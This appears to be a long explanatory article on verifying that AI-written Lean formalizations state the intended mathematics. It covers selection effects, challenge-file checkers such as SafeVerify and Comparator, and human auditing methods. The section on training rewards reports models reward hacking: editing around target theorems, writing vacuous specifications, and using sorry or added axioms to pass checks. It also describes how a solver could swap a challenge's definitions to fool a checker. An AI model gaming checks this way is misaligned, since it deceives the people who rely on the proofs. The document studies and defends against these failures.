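All these measures depend on the judgment of people who know both the mathematics and Lean. Usually several readers compare the English with the Lean, each without seeing the others' verdicts, and the majority verdict is used. Researchers often measure agreement beyond chance with Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of cases on which two readers agree and *c* is the share expected by chance.

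Pairs of readers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases in the sample of Aristotle's translations. On the harder set of translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, they agreed on 70% to 75%, with κ between 0.12 and 0.27, which is little better than chance. Some disagreements are about what counts as a faithful translation. For example, one source sentence included the claim that a certain map is a homomorphism. The Lean version used a Mathlib object whose type already guarantees this and stated only that the map is injective. One reader accepted the translation and two did not.

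Human reviewers also miss errors. AI reviewers with access to Lean flagged two translations that most humans had passed, and Lean confirmed that both were wrong. One left out the hypothesis *a* ≤ *b*, the unstated assumption about intervals described earlier, and was false without it.

Expert readers still catch failures that automated checks miss. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 Lean declarations, and that mainly AI models had checked whether the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the result. Meta had claimed to have translated 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find any without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the algebraic geometry portion had succeeded only on material already in Mathlib. These were forum comments and not a systematic audit,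 but a few readers found the failures without needing a new method.

### When the proof has to be translated too

A translator can also convert a written proof into Lean, so that Lean can check the argument as well as the theorem. This tests the argument only if the translation preserves any mistakes in the proof. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) tested seven models on this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, using 744 problems from miniF2F and another collection of competition mathematics.

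Language models first reworded each problem and proof in four ways without changing the mathematics. Every model's share of fully correct outputs changed with the wording. For example, Gemini-3.1-Pro ranged from 17.2% to 22.5% on miniF2F, and ProofBridge, a model trained for this task, fell from 21.3% on the original wording to 17.6% on two of the rewordings.

The researchers then made 2,637 small edits, each of which changed one number, reversed one symbol or deleted the reason for one step. A language model recorded whether the Lean output contained the edited version, the original or neither. One edit changed "Rewrite 4 as 2²" to "Rewrite 4 as 5²", and ProofBridge still produced a proof that 4 = 2². Among outputs that clearly contained one version or the other, five of the models kept an edited number or symbol in a proof 6% of the time on average. The two specialized systems did so 42%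 and 26% of the time.

The systems preserved edits to the statement more often, but not reliably. On miniF2F, ProofBridge preserved about 80% of them and Gemini-3.1-Pro about 23%. When Gemini lost an edit, it usually formalized the original problem. A system given a slight variation on a well-known theorem may therefore formalize the well-known theorem instead.

The instructions explain part of the failure on proofs. Gui and colleagues asked for Lean code that compiles, as is standard for these models, and a false step cannot compile unless the translator leaves its proof as `sorry`. Most of the models were also small provers trained to find proofs by any route. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that prompts that ask the model to keep errors visible might work better.

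### A theorem about ambiguity

The studies so far measure how often translation fails. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI system could ever translate every text reliably, though their paper is mainly about differences between OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version. They say informally that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in all cases.

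Their Example 4.1 is an imaginary textbook whose author lists polynomials *p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂, … with whole-number coefficients in the variables *n*, *x*₁, …, *x_k*. For some chosen *e*, the author defines *n_e* as the least natural number *n* for which *p_e*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x_k*) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets *r_e* = 1/(*n_e* + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (*r_e* + 1)² = *r_e*² + 2*r_e* + 1.

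The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if *n_e* exists. If the equation has a solution for every *n*, there is no least *n* without a solution, and *r_e* is not a number. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must translate the remark if *n_e* exists and decline otherwise.

Lean's compiler does not enforce this. If the polynomial is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, the equation always has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0, so *n_e* does not exist. A translator can still define it with Mathlib's `sInf`, which returns the least member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Then *n_e* is 0 and *r_e* is 1, and Lean accepts a one-word proof of the identity.

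The proof of the theorem uses the Solvability Complexity Index, which counts how many limits a computer must take to reach an answer. The halting problem needs one limit. A computer can run the program for *s* steps and answer "yes" if it has stopped and "no" otherwise. As *s* grows, the answer changes at most once and ends up correct, but in general there is no way to be sure that a "no" is final.

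Deciding whether *n_e* exists needs two limits. Given bounds *t* and *s*, the procedure answers "yes" if some *n* up to *t* has no solution with all the *x*'s up to *s*. First *s* grows while *t* stays fixed, so the search eventually finds every solution that exists for those *n*. Then *t* grows, so the search eventually includes every candidate for *n_e*.

One limit is not enough, because polynomial equations can imitate programs. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem shows how to turn any program into a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given *n* exactly when the program stops on input *n*. Nine unknowns are enough, so the theorem assumes that *k* is at least 9 and that the list contains every polynomial of this kind. Deciding whether *n_e* exists then means deciding whether a given program fails to stop on at least one input. No algorithm can do that for every program, even with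 a device that solves the halting problem.

Bastounis and colleagues then add further conditions of the form "for every *z* there is a *w*" to the definition of *n_e*. For each whole number *l* from 2 upwards, this gives a version that needs exactly *l* limits. A translator that handled all the versions would solve a problem that no finite number of limits can solve. In this sense the task is "harder than any computational problem", where the comparison covers only problems with a finite index.

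### How far the theorem reaches

The mathematics is a standard kind of argument, and what it implies for translation depends on three assumptions.

The obstacle largely disappears without the requirement that the translator always give either a faithful translation or a verdict that none is possible. A translator could search for a proof that *n_e* exists, translate only if it finds one, and otherwise report that it doesn't know or ask the author. It would then not mistranslate the remark. Lean can enforce the need for a proof, since Mathlib's `Nat.find` requires a proof that some number has a given property before it returns the least such number.

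The theorem also assumes that a sentence about a number that does not exist has no faithful translation. One could instead make the hidden assumption part of the claim. If `B e m` means that the equation for *p_e* has no solution at *m*, this compiles for every *e*:

```
def claim (e : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∃ n : ℕ, IsLeast {m | B e m} n ∧
    ∃ r : ℚ, r = 1 / (n + 1) ∧ (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1
```

In words, there is a least such *n*, and the number *r* made from it satisfies the identity. The claim is true if *n_e* exists and false if it doesn't. The translator doesn't need to know which, because that question is left to whoever tries to prove the claim, as with any open problem. This version shows the reader that the remark depends on the existence of *n_e*, which the default value hid, though one can object that the author took that existence for granted and never meant to assert it.

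Finally, the theorem rules out a single method that works for every *e*, but the question may be easy for a particular *e*. For *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, it can be settled in one line. Similarly, the halting problem has no general solution, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop. The limit also applies to a person who translates by following fixed rules, and mathematicians can still read each other's definitions.

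A short argument is enough to expose three of the translation errors described above (the missing *a* ≤ *b*, the matrix without an inverse and the loop that never moves), once somebody looks in the right place. None of the three depends on an undecidable question.

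## When the AI that seeks the proof also writes the statement

The error rates so far are shares of all the formal statements that people or machines wrote. Someone who uses an AI prover mostly sees the statements it managed to prove, and misformalizations can be far more common among those because proof search selects for errors that make a statement easier to prove. A prover never proves a false statement, occasionally proves a faithful statement of a hard problem, and almost always proves a statement that an error has made easy.

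### The arithmetic of selection

The numbers in this example are invented. A system translates 1,000 true claims into Lean. Of the resulting statements, 800 are faithful, 100 are false, and 100 are trivially true, which here means that an error has made them much easier to prove than the claim. The prover proves 95% of the trivially true statements and none of the false ones. The last two columns give the number of proofs if it also proves 30% of the faithful statements, and if it proves only 5% of them:

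| Kind of statement | Written | Proved, at 30% | Proved, at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 800 | 240 | 40 |
| Trivially true | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| False | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 335 | 135 |

At 30%, 95 of the 335 proofs (28%) are of wrong statements, compared with 95 of 135 (70%) at 5%. The translations are the same in both cases, and only the difficulty of the mathematics differs. A proof is therefore weaker evidence for the claim when the real problems are harder for the prover.

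In general, let *f* be the share of faithful statements and *t* the share of trivially true ones, and let *s* and *q* be the prover's success rates on each. The share of its proofs that concern wrong statements is

*tq* / (*tq* + *fs*).

If *s* is 5% and the other figures stay the same, *t* would have to fall from 10% to about 0.2% for fewer than one proof in twenty to be of a wrong statement.

A system that writes its own statements can do worse, because it can try again. Suppose that, given faithful statements, the prover can always prove 5% of the claims and never the rest. It writes up to ten independent translations of each claim and stops when it has proved one. For a claim it cannot prove faithfully, each translation has a 9.5% chance of being trivially true and proved, so the chance of at least one proof in ten tries is 1 − 0.905¹⁰, or 63%. The system would produce proofs for about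 65% of the claims, and 93% of those proofs would be of wrong statements. Real translations of the same sentence resemble each other, so ten of them are less likely to include a trivially true one than ten independent translations, but extra tries still raise the share of proofs that are of wrong statements.

Google DeepMind regularly runs its prover AlphaProof on the open collection Formal Conjectures, looking for proofs and disproofs. According to the paper *Formal Conjectures*, people who inspect the results mainly find misformalizations. This fits the arithmetic, since *s* is close to zero for open research problems. By 2 October 2026 the maintainers had merged 511 fixes of misformalizations, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026). *Formal Conjectures* had counted 291, but the two papers seem to count differently, since the later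 one also gives about half as many statements.

This kind of selection does not depend on Lean. Google DeepMind tried an AI system on 700 of Erdős's problems, with proofs written in ordinary language. According to the summary in *agentic strategy design for math proofs*, an AI verifier passed about 200 candidate solutions, of which 63 were technically correct. Of those 63, 50 solved the wrong problem because the system had misread the question.

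Ammanamanchi and colleagues attribute Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 124 to a weak formulation, but that may not be why it succeeded. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, which Aristotle's proof never used. The same proof therefore works without the hypothesis, so on this account the mistake did not affect the result. Both accounts could be right if the statement was also too weak in some other way.

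### A lemma that took nineteen minutes

PrimeNumberTheorem+ is a collaborative project to formalize the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are up to a given size, and related results. In January 2026, one group was trying to show that for large *n*, the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to *n* is not highly abundant, meaning that some smaller number has divisors with at least as large a sum. One step needed an inequality about a ratio of products of primes. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had formalized the written inequality, and the mathematician Terence Tao had looked over the result.

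The rest went quickly, according to the project's chat thread *Explicit estimates, outstanding tasks v2* (2026). Alex Kontorovich took on the lemma at 22:19 on 9 January and reported at 22:38 that AlphaProof had proved it. Tao approved the proof at 23:01. Meanwhile the participants discussed how to label AI-written proofs and whether anyone should tidy the code.

By the next day a contributor had pointed out that the statement was wrong. As Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, explained, several of its divisions were divisions of natural numbers, which round down, so the exponent 3/2 had become 1. The same thing happens here:

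```
example (x : ℝ) : x ^ (3 / 2) = x := by norm_num
```

Tao thought the fault was probably his, because he had not reviewed Copilot's translation, which compiled and "looked" right, carefully enough. He approved a repair that corrected the statement and deleted the proof, and opened a new task for the inequality he had meant.

Tao concluded that a person formalizing a lemma may notice that it is suspiciously easy or oddly stated, while an AI tool may not. He also thought the project would have found the error eventually, when somebody tried to use the lemma in a later proof and it did not fit, provided that the statements of the final theorems were right. No later proof depends on a final theorem, so errors in its statement would not be found this way. Later use also cannot expose errors in lemmas that nobody uses. A few days later, Kontorovich found a wrong exponent in another lemma, which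 no other part of the project had cited.

The same thread also has an error in the other direction. On 9 January Aristotle refuted a lemma about small primes with the counterexample *n* = 9, *M* = 9, *L* = 2, *p* = 2. Within about three hours Tao found that some factors of log *n* should have been log *n*/log 2. People also found the same condition missing from three other statements. The thread records at least six misstated lemmas in four days, and only the one that AlphaProof proved seems to have passed review with a proof.

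### Aristotle on 823 textbook problems

In *From 67% to 97%* (2026), the mathematician Igor Rivin gave Aristotle 823 problems from *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*, a classic collection by George Pólya and Gábor Szegő. Aristotle returned a compiled proof without `sorry` for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formalizations were faithful. That is about 803 proofs and 554 faithful statements. Even if every faithful statement had a proof, at least 249 of the proofs, or 31%, were of unfaithful statements.

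In one of his examples, the problem is to prove that the weights 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can weigh any whole number of units in exactly one way if weights may go on both pans. For instance, an object of 5 units balances the 9 if the 3 and the 1 sit beside it. Aristotle proved that there is always a way but left out the claim that there is only one. In the other two examples, it proved some preliminary lemmas but never stated the main theorem, yet all three files compiled.

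In January, Rivin's *From 2.8% to 100%* (2026) had reported a very different result, "100% verification success" on 80 problems from the same book, and named the speed of submission as the new bottleneck. It counted a problem as a success if Lean accepted the proof. Another model, DeepSeek V3.2, drafted the statements, and Aristotle corrected them before proving them. In the worked example, Aristotle only replaced names that Lean did not recognize, which was harmless. But a system that can revise a statement until it finds a proof is bound to remove false statements, and nothing in the process pushes it to remove weak ones. This may be why Aristotle ended up with so few unprovable statements and so many wrong ones.

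The 67.3% figure is rough because the post has not been peer reviewed, promotes Rivin's own system, which scored 97.4%, and does not say who or what judged the statements. Rivin's companion benchmark from three days earlier, *Polya-Szego Lean 4 Formalization Benchmark* (2026), used Claude Opus 4.6, a kind of judge whose weaknesses were described earlier. In that benchmark, 64 of the 317 problem texts were corrupt, mostly because the scan had paired a problem with the solution to a different one. If the larger set had similar damage, some of the errors counted against Aristotle came from corrupt texts. In *Beyond Compilation*, which used different material, human readers accepted 47 of the 53 Aristotle translations that compiled, or 89%.

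### When a successful check is the training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. If the reward is for passing a check, training makes the model more likely to produce output that passes, as well as filtering its output. In the clearest case, Huang and colleagues rewarded a model only for output that compiled, and it answered every problem with the same irrelevant theorem. Researchers have since documented subtler cases.

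*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a prover that was rewarded if its code compiled and the target theorem was still there. The model could edit everything around the theorem, and its developers found severe "reward hacking", or earning the reward without doing the task. They fixed the checks, retrained the model, and compared the two versions' proofs on 1,024 training problems. The earlier model was good at writing proofs that passed the old checks but contained cheats. The retrained model produced more valid proofs.

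The others concern programs, where a specification serves as the formal statement. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for writing code that a verifier could prove correct. One task, Cowbell Packing, had a specification that required only a nonnegative result, so a program that always returned 0 would have met it. In another task, the prompt contained a helper function that already did the work, and the model returned it. The outputs soon became short and nearly identical. The verifier worked properly throughout, and the fault lay in what the researchers had given it to verify.

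A model that writes specifications can avoid a difficult proof even more easily, by writing a specification that guarantees nothing or one that requires a condition no input can meet. The latter is the program version of a vacuous statement. *SpecRL* (2026) points out that such a specification can score higher than a serious attempt that fails to verify, so training would teach the model to prefer it. *SpecRL* gives these outputs a reward of zero.

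Rewarding only complete success leaves a model little to learn from on hard tasks. The method in *AuXSpec* (2026) compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing when they all score zero. In specification writing, all attempts failed in 37% of groups for the larger of two models and 47% for the smaller. Partial credit for passing the early stages made the scores differ in most of these groups, but it also rewarded shortcuts such as `sorry`, an added axiom or `native_decide`. The developers had to write a rule against each one.

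Another approach uses a language model as a judge. *ReForm* rewards the model being trained only if its statement compiles and the judge finds it consistent with the problem, and adds a second reward for accurate criticism of its own drafts. This removes the crude failures, but the model is then learning to satisfy the judge, so statements with errors that the judge tends to miss will still get the full reward.

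### Writing the challenge first

The usual remedy is a challenge file, which a person or group not controlled by the prover's developers writes before anyone looks for a proof. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) argued for such files for open problems generally, because they give everybody the same target. In the same discussion, Boris Alexeev, who had used Aristotle on problem 124, called misformalization the biggest problem in cases where nobody is trying to cheat.

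Someone must then confirm that the prover kept to the challenge, and comparing the text of the two theorems is not enough. A challenge might read:

```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  2 ≤ p ∧ ∀ d, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p

theorem infinitely_many_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, n < p ∧ IsPrime p := by
  sorry
```

A solver could copy the theorem word for word and replace the definition above it with `p % 2 = 1`, the property of being odd. The checker would then accept the short proof given earlier.

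The tool SafeVerify catches this. It reruns the kernel on the compiled versions of both files and checks that the solution contains everything the challenge declares. Each theorem must have the same name and statement, and each definition must have the same content. The solution may use only the three standard axioms. Two of Rivin's examples would have failed the first comparison because the main theorem was missing.

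Comparator does the same job on exported data, with the protection against hostile code described earlier. The Lean Focused Research Organization developed it with advice from the organizers of a series of AI mathematics competitions. According to its documentation (*Comparator*), it checks that everything the challenge's statement uses, down to Lean's basic definitions, is the same in the solution. It also checks the axioms and replays the proof in Lean's kernel, and in Nanoda if the user asks for it. The check is safe only if the user has not already compiled the solution, because a malicious file could alter the challenge. In December 2025, Rute still considered Comparator a beta version at best (*Does anyone use Comparator?*, 2025). By 2026, LeanEval, a public benchmark run by Lean's developers, was using it on every submission. LeanEval copies only the solver's proof files into a clean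 version of the problem and ignores all other files, including any edited challenge.

Some challenges leave a definition for the solver to fill in, which allows the trick described earlier for the 1997 olympiad problem. In an example from *Comparator*'s documentation, the solver must fill in whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and could write `RiemannHypothesis` instead of `True` or `False`. Comparator would accept this, so its developers insist that another verifier, possibly a person, check every solution that fills in a definition. *SafeVerify*'s documentation describes a related weakness. If a finished definition in the challenge refers to an unfinished one, the solver can rewrite both.

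### Errors in the challenge

Neither tool can tell whether the challenge is faithful, so it matters who wrote it. For the repository *Almost all primes are partially regular*, the system AxiomProver received a problem in ordinary mathematical language and produced two files, its own translation of the problem and a proof. The instructions explain how to use Comparator to check the proof against the translation. This check rules out an invalid proof or a switch of theorem between the two files, but it doesn't protect against the selection effect, because the same system wrote both. A challenge file extracted from a finished proof has the same limitation, though it leaves the reader much less code to study.

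For famous conjectures, a better target usually exists. In the discussion of standards that Rute had begun, Elliot Glazer thought that people had already scrutinized Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis thoroughly. Timothy Chow thought that an ordinary lemma in a preprint was much harder to deal with. Nobody has written a challenge for it in advance, and the average referee would struggle to establish that the Lean theorem and the printed one are the same. He suggested setting that case aside for now, though it includes most new theorems.

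Even a target that independent people wrote in advance can be wrong, and a large pool of such targets is again subject to selection. AlphaProof's successes on Formal Conjectures, where all the statements are of this kind, still mainly reveal errors in the statements. Careful preparation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For the Annals of Mathematics dataset, people formalized and reviewed 50 theorems from the journal, then ran several AI audits on each file, which found mistakes in 11 of the formalizations. In seven more, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false without it. The team corrected these before releasing the statements as challenges on LeanEval, where AxiomProver had proved 40 of them by 2 October 2026. Nobody has reported another misformalization since the release. But nobody has to reread a statement to award points for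 its proof, so a remaining error that made a statement easier to prove could have been counted as a solved problem.

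## How people check that a statement says what was meant

Somebody has to compare each formal statement with the intended claim, and Lean can do only part of that work. Specialists recognized this long before AI systems wrote proofs. In 1998 Robert Pollack split the problem of believing a machine-checked proof into a formal question, whether the proof is valid in the system, and an informal one, whether the theorem means what people think it means. Freek Wiedijk showed in 2012 that many proof assistants could not correctly read back formulas they had printed, so a user could misjudge which theorem the system had proved. In 2016 Mark Adams called for independent audits of large formalizations, using the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture as his example.

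### Reading the dependencies

The dependencies of a formal statement are all the definitions it uses, directly or through other definitions. To read the statement, a person looks up each definition in it, then the definitions those use, and stops only at definitions from a library that people have reviewed.

Carleson's theorem is a short example. A Fourier series expresses a periodic function as a sum of waves, and the theorem concerns whether the sum gives back the function. Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean*, state it this way:

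```
theorem classical_carleson {f : ℝ → ℂ}
    (cont_f : Continuous f) (periodic_f : f.Periodic (2 * π)) :
    ∀ᵐ x, Tendsto (partialFourierSum · f x) atTop (nhds (f x))
```

The hypotheses are that f is continuous and repeats every 2π. The conclusion is that the partial sums at x converge to f(x) for every x outside a set of measure zero. Everything here comes from Mathlib except `partialFourierSum`, so the reader looks that up:

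```
def partialFourierSum (N : ℕ) (f : ℝ → ℂ) (x : ℝ) : ℂ :=
  ∑ n ∈ Finset.Icc (-(N : ℤ)) N,
    fourierCoeffOn Real.two_pi_pos f n * fourier n (x : AddCircle (2 * π))
```

This adds up the waves with frequencies from −N to N, each multiplied by its coefficient. The other names are defined in Mathlib, so the reader can stop here. The formal theorem also assumes that the function is `Continuous`. Carleson proved his theorem in 1966 for square-integrable functions, a much larger class, so the formal theorem is weaker than his, as the paper makes clear.

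The project's main theorem is a generalization to a wide class of spaces and needs many more definitions. The team collected all of them in one file with the main statements. That file has 170 of the project's roughly 35,600 lines, so someone who wants to know what the project proved can skip the rest. The team also used Comparator to check that the finished proof establishes the statements in that file.

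*MechAlign* (2026) describes LeanTrace, a program that compiles such a reading list automatically. It starts from the theorem's statement and adds every declaration that the statement mentions. It then goes through the contents of each definition and every field of each structure, because a condition in a field can matter even if the theorem never mentions it. It records the statement of each lemma but skips the proof, which is safe because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal.

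The cost of reading therefore depends on the definitions behind a statement and not on the length of its proof. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, give Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of a simple statement with a very hard proof. They add that an elementary fact about a complicated object can have a hard statement and a simple proof. Four cases show the range:

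| Claim | Lines of Lean beyond Mathlib behind the statement | Size of the formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | None | About 13 million lines |
| Carleson's theorem, general version | 170 | About 35,600 lines in the whole project |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 | Not given, but the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines |
| Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 | No proof exists |

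The last two rows come from Buzzard's post on Xena. Mathlib lacks some notions that the Hodge conjecture needs, such as the cycle class map, so the proposed formal statement has to build them. The Hodge figure may include lemmas as well as definitions, in which case a reader could skip some of it. A finite simple group is a finite group that cannot be broken down into smaller ones. The classification lists them all, as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification in Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code. Of the 250,000 imported lines, the 5,600 with the definitions determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups there.

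Commelin and Topaz count several thousand definitions behind a single theorem from their own project, too many for anyone to read. Most of them are in Mathlib. LeanTrace also stops at the edge of the library, keeping only the names and types of the definitions there. This can leave errors unnoticed, because many of the errors described earlier came from sound library definitions that the translator had misunderstood. For example, the type of Mathlib's power function shows that it takes two real numbers and returns a third, but not that it gives 1 for the cube root of −8. Readers have to know the library's conventions as well as trust its definitions.

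Auditors use checklists to make the comparison systematic. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), about a result in complexity theory, sorts each Lean declaration by how it compares with the source paper. A declaration is unfaithful if it adds hypotheses, changes quantifiers or weakens the conclusion. A separate category covers extra hypotheses that appear necessary for a faithful formal version. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) records each condition that the source leaves out, where the source passes over it and how the formal statement deals with it. One label is for conditions that come only from the formal encoding and have no mathematical content.

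The first of these checklists covers only changes that make a theorem easier to prove. Those are the right changes to check for once Lean has accepted a proof, because a change that made the theorem false would have prevented the proof, and a stronger theorem still implies the intended one.

### Testing the hypotheses and the negation

Reading is slow, and reviewers overlook things. Lean can help by proving facts about the statement itself.

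The simplest test is to find an example that satisfies all the hypotheses. For instance, the formal version of the olympiad problem about a periodic word wrongly counted 0 as a period. The easiest word to try, one letter repeated forever, fails the hypotheses, so anyone who had tried it would have found the error before a prover exploited it.

An example that satisfies a theorem's hypotheses shows that they can hold, but not that they hold often enough. If a definition of continuity puts "there exists δ" before "for every ε", the only functions continuous at every point of the real line are the constant ones. The function f = 0 then satisfies the hypotheses of a theorem about continuous functions, although the theorem covers almost none of the intended cases. The example should therefore be a typical case, not the most trivial one.

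Trying to prove the negation exposes false statements. Lean accepts this refutation of the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that forgot about zero:

```
example : ¬ ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

This test misses any error that leaves the statement true, including one that makes it vacuous or too weak. It also misses false statements whose counterexamples are hard to find. For example, the misstated cube-root problem in miniF2F fails at about −143.6, a number built from √5, so a search through small integers would not find it.

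### Consequences and special cases

If a formal statement is too weak, it will not yield everything that should follow from the intended claim. A definition should also give the right answer in known cases, both where the answer is yes and where it is no. For the definition of `IsPrime` that really means "odd", two lines are enough:

```
example : ¬ IsPrime 2 := by unfold IsPrime; norm_num
example : IsPrime 9 := by unfold IsPrime; norm_num
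```

The choice of test cases matters. From 3 to 8, the odd numbers are exactly the primes, so someone who tested only those six numbers would have found nothing wrong. Checking that a statement has the expected consequences does not reveal that it is too strong. The false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, implies the true one and therefore every special case of it.

Becker and colleagues used this test on their main theorem by deriving `classical_carleson` from it. They reasonably call this some evidence that the general theorem is correctly stated. The derivation would have failed if an error had made the general theorem useless on the real line, but it would not have revealed an error that affected only more exotic spaces.

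A uniqueness theorem is a much stronger check on a definition than a list of cases. If Lean proves that an object has certain properties and that any other object with those properties is essentially the same, the reader can ignore how the definition works and check only the properties. Becker and colleagues call this the best case. The reader still has to read the definitions of the properties, but these are often shorter and more familiar.

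### A second formalization

Two people can formalize the same notion independently and ask Lean to prove that the results agree. Here the correct definition of a prime is compared with Mathlib's:

```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  2 ≤ p ∧ ∀ d, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p

example (p : ℕ) : IsPrime p ↔ Nat.Prime p :=
  Nat.prime_def.symm
```

Mathlib defines a prime using products rather than divisors: p is not 1, and if p = *ab*, then *a* or *b* is 1. A mistake in one definition would probably not have a matching mistake in the other, so their agreement is evidence that both say what was meant.

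For whole theorems the test is less reliable, because a proof that one implies the other may not use the first. *SemantEq* (2026) therefore examines the complete proof that Lean's kernel checks, and does not count a mention of the first statement if the proof only discards it. The method's automatic search still wrongly accepted two versions of an exercise from a topology textbook by James Munkres as equivalent. One version required an extra ordering on the space, which its conclusion never used, and the search supplied an ordering that every topological space has. The stricter examination rejected the same proof. The extra requirement does no harm here, because such an ordering always exists, but the example shows how a search can fill in a requirement that the other statement does not have.

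Proving two translations of a theorem equivalent does not reveal a mistake that both contain. If two translators both forget the hypothesis *a* ≤ *b* in a theorem about the interval from *a* to *b*, their statements will be equivalent but false. Shared mistakes are more likely when both translations come from the same model or the same flawed text.

### Later use

A misstated lemma tends to cause trouble when somebody needs it. For example, if the extreme value theorem is stated with its quantifiers swapped, a later proof that relies on it for a single point where f is largest will stall. Tao expected the same to happen with the misstated inequality in PrimeNumberTheorem+.

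Testing through use benefits definitions more than theorems, because other people use definitions again and again. In the discussion that Rute began about standards for Lean proofs, Joseph Myers said that a few proved facts may be enough to show that a definition means what its author intended, but that many more may be needed before anyone can prove significant results with it. At the time, Formal Conjectures had more than 4,000 lines of definitions and related code waiting to go into Mathlib, where other people's use would test them.

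Checking a statement by using it in later proofs doesn't work for statements that nobody uses, which in most projects include the final theorem. It can also take years, and it tests only the cases that later proofs need.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

The Liquid Tensor Experiment, which combined several of these tests, produced the best-known attempt to convince outsiders that a set of definitions was right. On 5 December 2020 Peter Scholze challenged the Lean community to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. According to Commelin and Topaz, he had said that it might be his most important theorem so far and had found it almost impossible to keep all the objects in the proof in his head at once. Lee's *(auto)formalization, but why* (2026) cites the project as one whose real purpose was to find out whether a proof was correct. The team started with statements, and Commelin's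 *liquid tensor experiment* (2021) reported that by 20 January 2021 the team had formalized the statement of a key intermediate theorem before its proof. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) announced the full result on 14 July 2022.

The theorem concerns two objects, for numbers 0 < *p′* < *p* ≤ 1. One is a space of measures on a profinite set S, which is a limit of finite sets. The other is a *p*-Banach space V, a complete vector space in which multiplying a vector by a number *a* multiplies its length by |*a*|*ᵖ*. The groups Ext*ⁱ* roughly describe the ways of combining two objects into larger ones. The theorem is that, for these two objects, the groups are zero whenever *i* is at least 1.

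The Lean statement is only a few lines long, but it is only as good as the definition of `Ext`. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* recalls a joke in the team that they might have accidentally defined `Ext` to be zero always, which would have made the theorem trivial. They then added a folder of examples to the project, written for mathematicians with little experience of Lean. It covers each object in the statement:

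| Object | What the team proved in Lean | What this excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | They form an ordered field without gaps, and any other such field matches them in exactly one way | Any other number system |
| Profinite sets | Each has the three properties in the textbook definition, and every space with those properties gives one | Missing or unwanted spaces |
| *p*-Banach spaces | The sequences for which the sum of \|*aᵢ*\|*ᵖ* is finite form one | A definition that nothing satisfies |
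| Measures | The space is isomorphic to one that they built separately from linear functionals | An error in only one of the two constructions |
| Ext | Ext¹(ℤ/*n*, ℤ/*n*) is isomorphic to ℤ/*n*, and a universal property determines the Ext groups | Groups that are always zero |

The calculation with ℤ/*n* is a beginner's exercise, but it is enough to show that the project's `Ext` is not always zero. For *n* = 2, the answer is ℤ/2, which has two elements, whereas a zero `Ext` would have only one. The two elements correspond to the two ways of building a commutative group of four elements from two copies of ℤ/2. The universal property gives stronger evidence because it is a uniqueness theorem, but it relies on a notion that Mathlib did not yet have, so readers have to check the project's own definition of that notion.

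Commelin and Topaz compare this approach to the "duck test", in which something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck probably is one. They argue that the method is practical because the examples can be much shorter and easier to read than the definitions. They acknowledge that this evidence is not a proof. The team that wrote the definitions also chose the examples, and a mistake that affected only the particular spaces in the theorem could have survived. Comparing the final theorem with the announced target also takes some care, because an update that the Lean community published before the proof was complete placed S in a larger universe (Lean's way of distinguishing sizes of collections) than the finished theorem does.

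The two mathematicians also thought such errors were rare in practice, because an honest human author has a mental picture of the objects and notices when their formal versions behave strangely. This is a good reason to trust the Liquid Tensor Experiment, but it does not apply to a library that AI systems wrote.

### When a proof is evidence for the definitions

Nobody has vouched for Axiom's 5,600 lines after a comparable reading. Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's code proves it. The selection effect described earlier is that an AI system's successes include a high share of bad statements. Buzzard's view and this effect can both be right, depending on which kinds of error are likely.

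Suppose a typo in the definition of one sporadic group reduced it to a group with a single element. The real group, which is still finite and simple, would then be missing from the list, so the formal statement would be false and no proof could exist. Most mistakes in the definition of a particular group on the list would have the same effect, so Lean's acceptance of the proof rules them out, including ones that a tired reader would miss.

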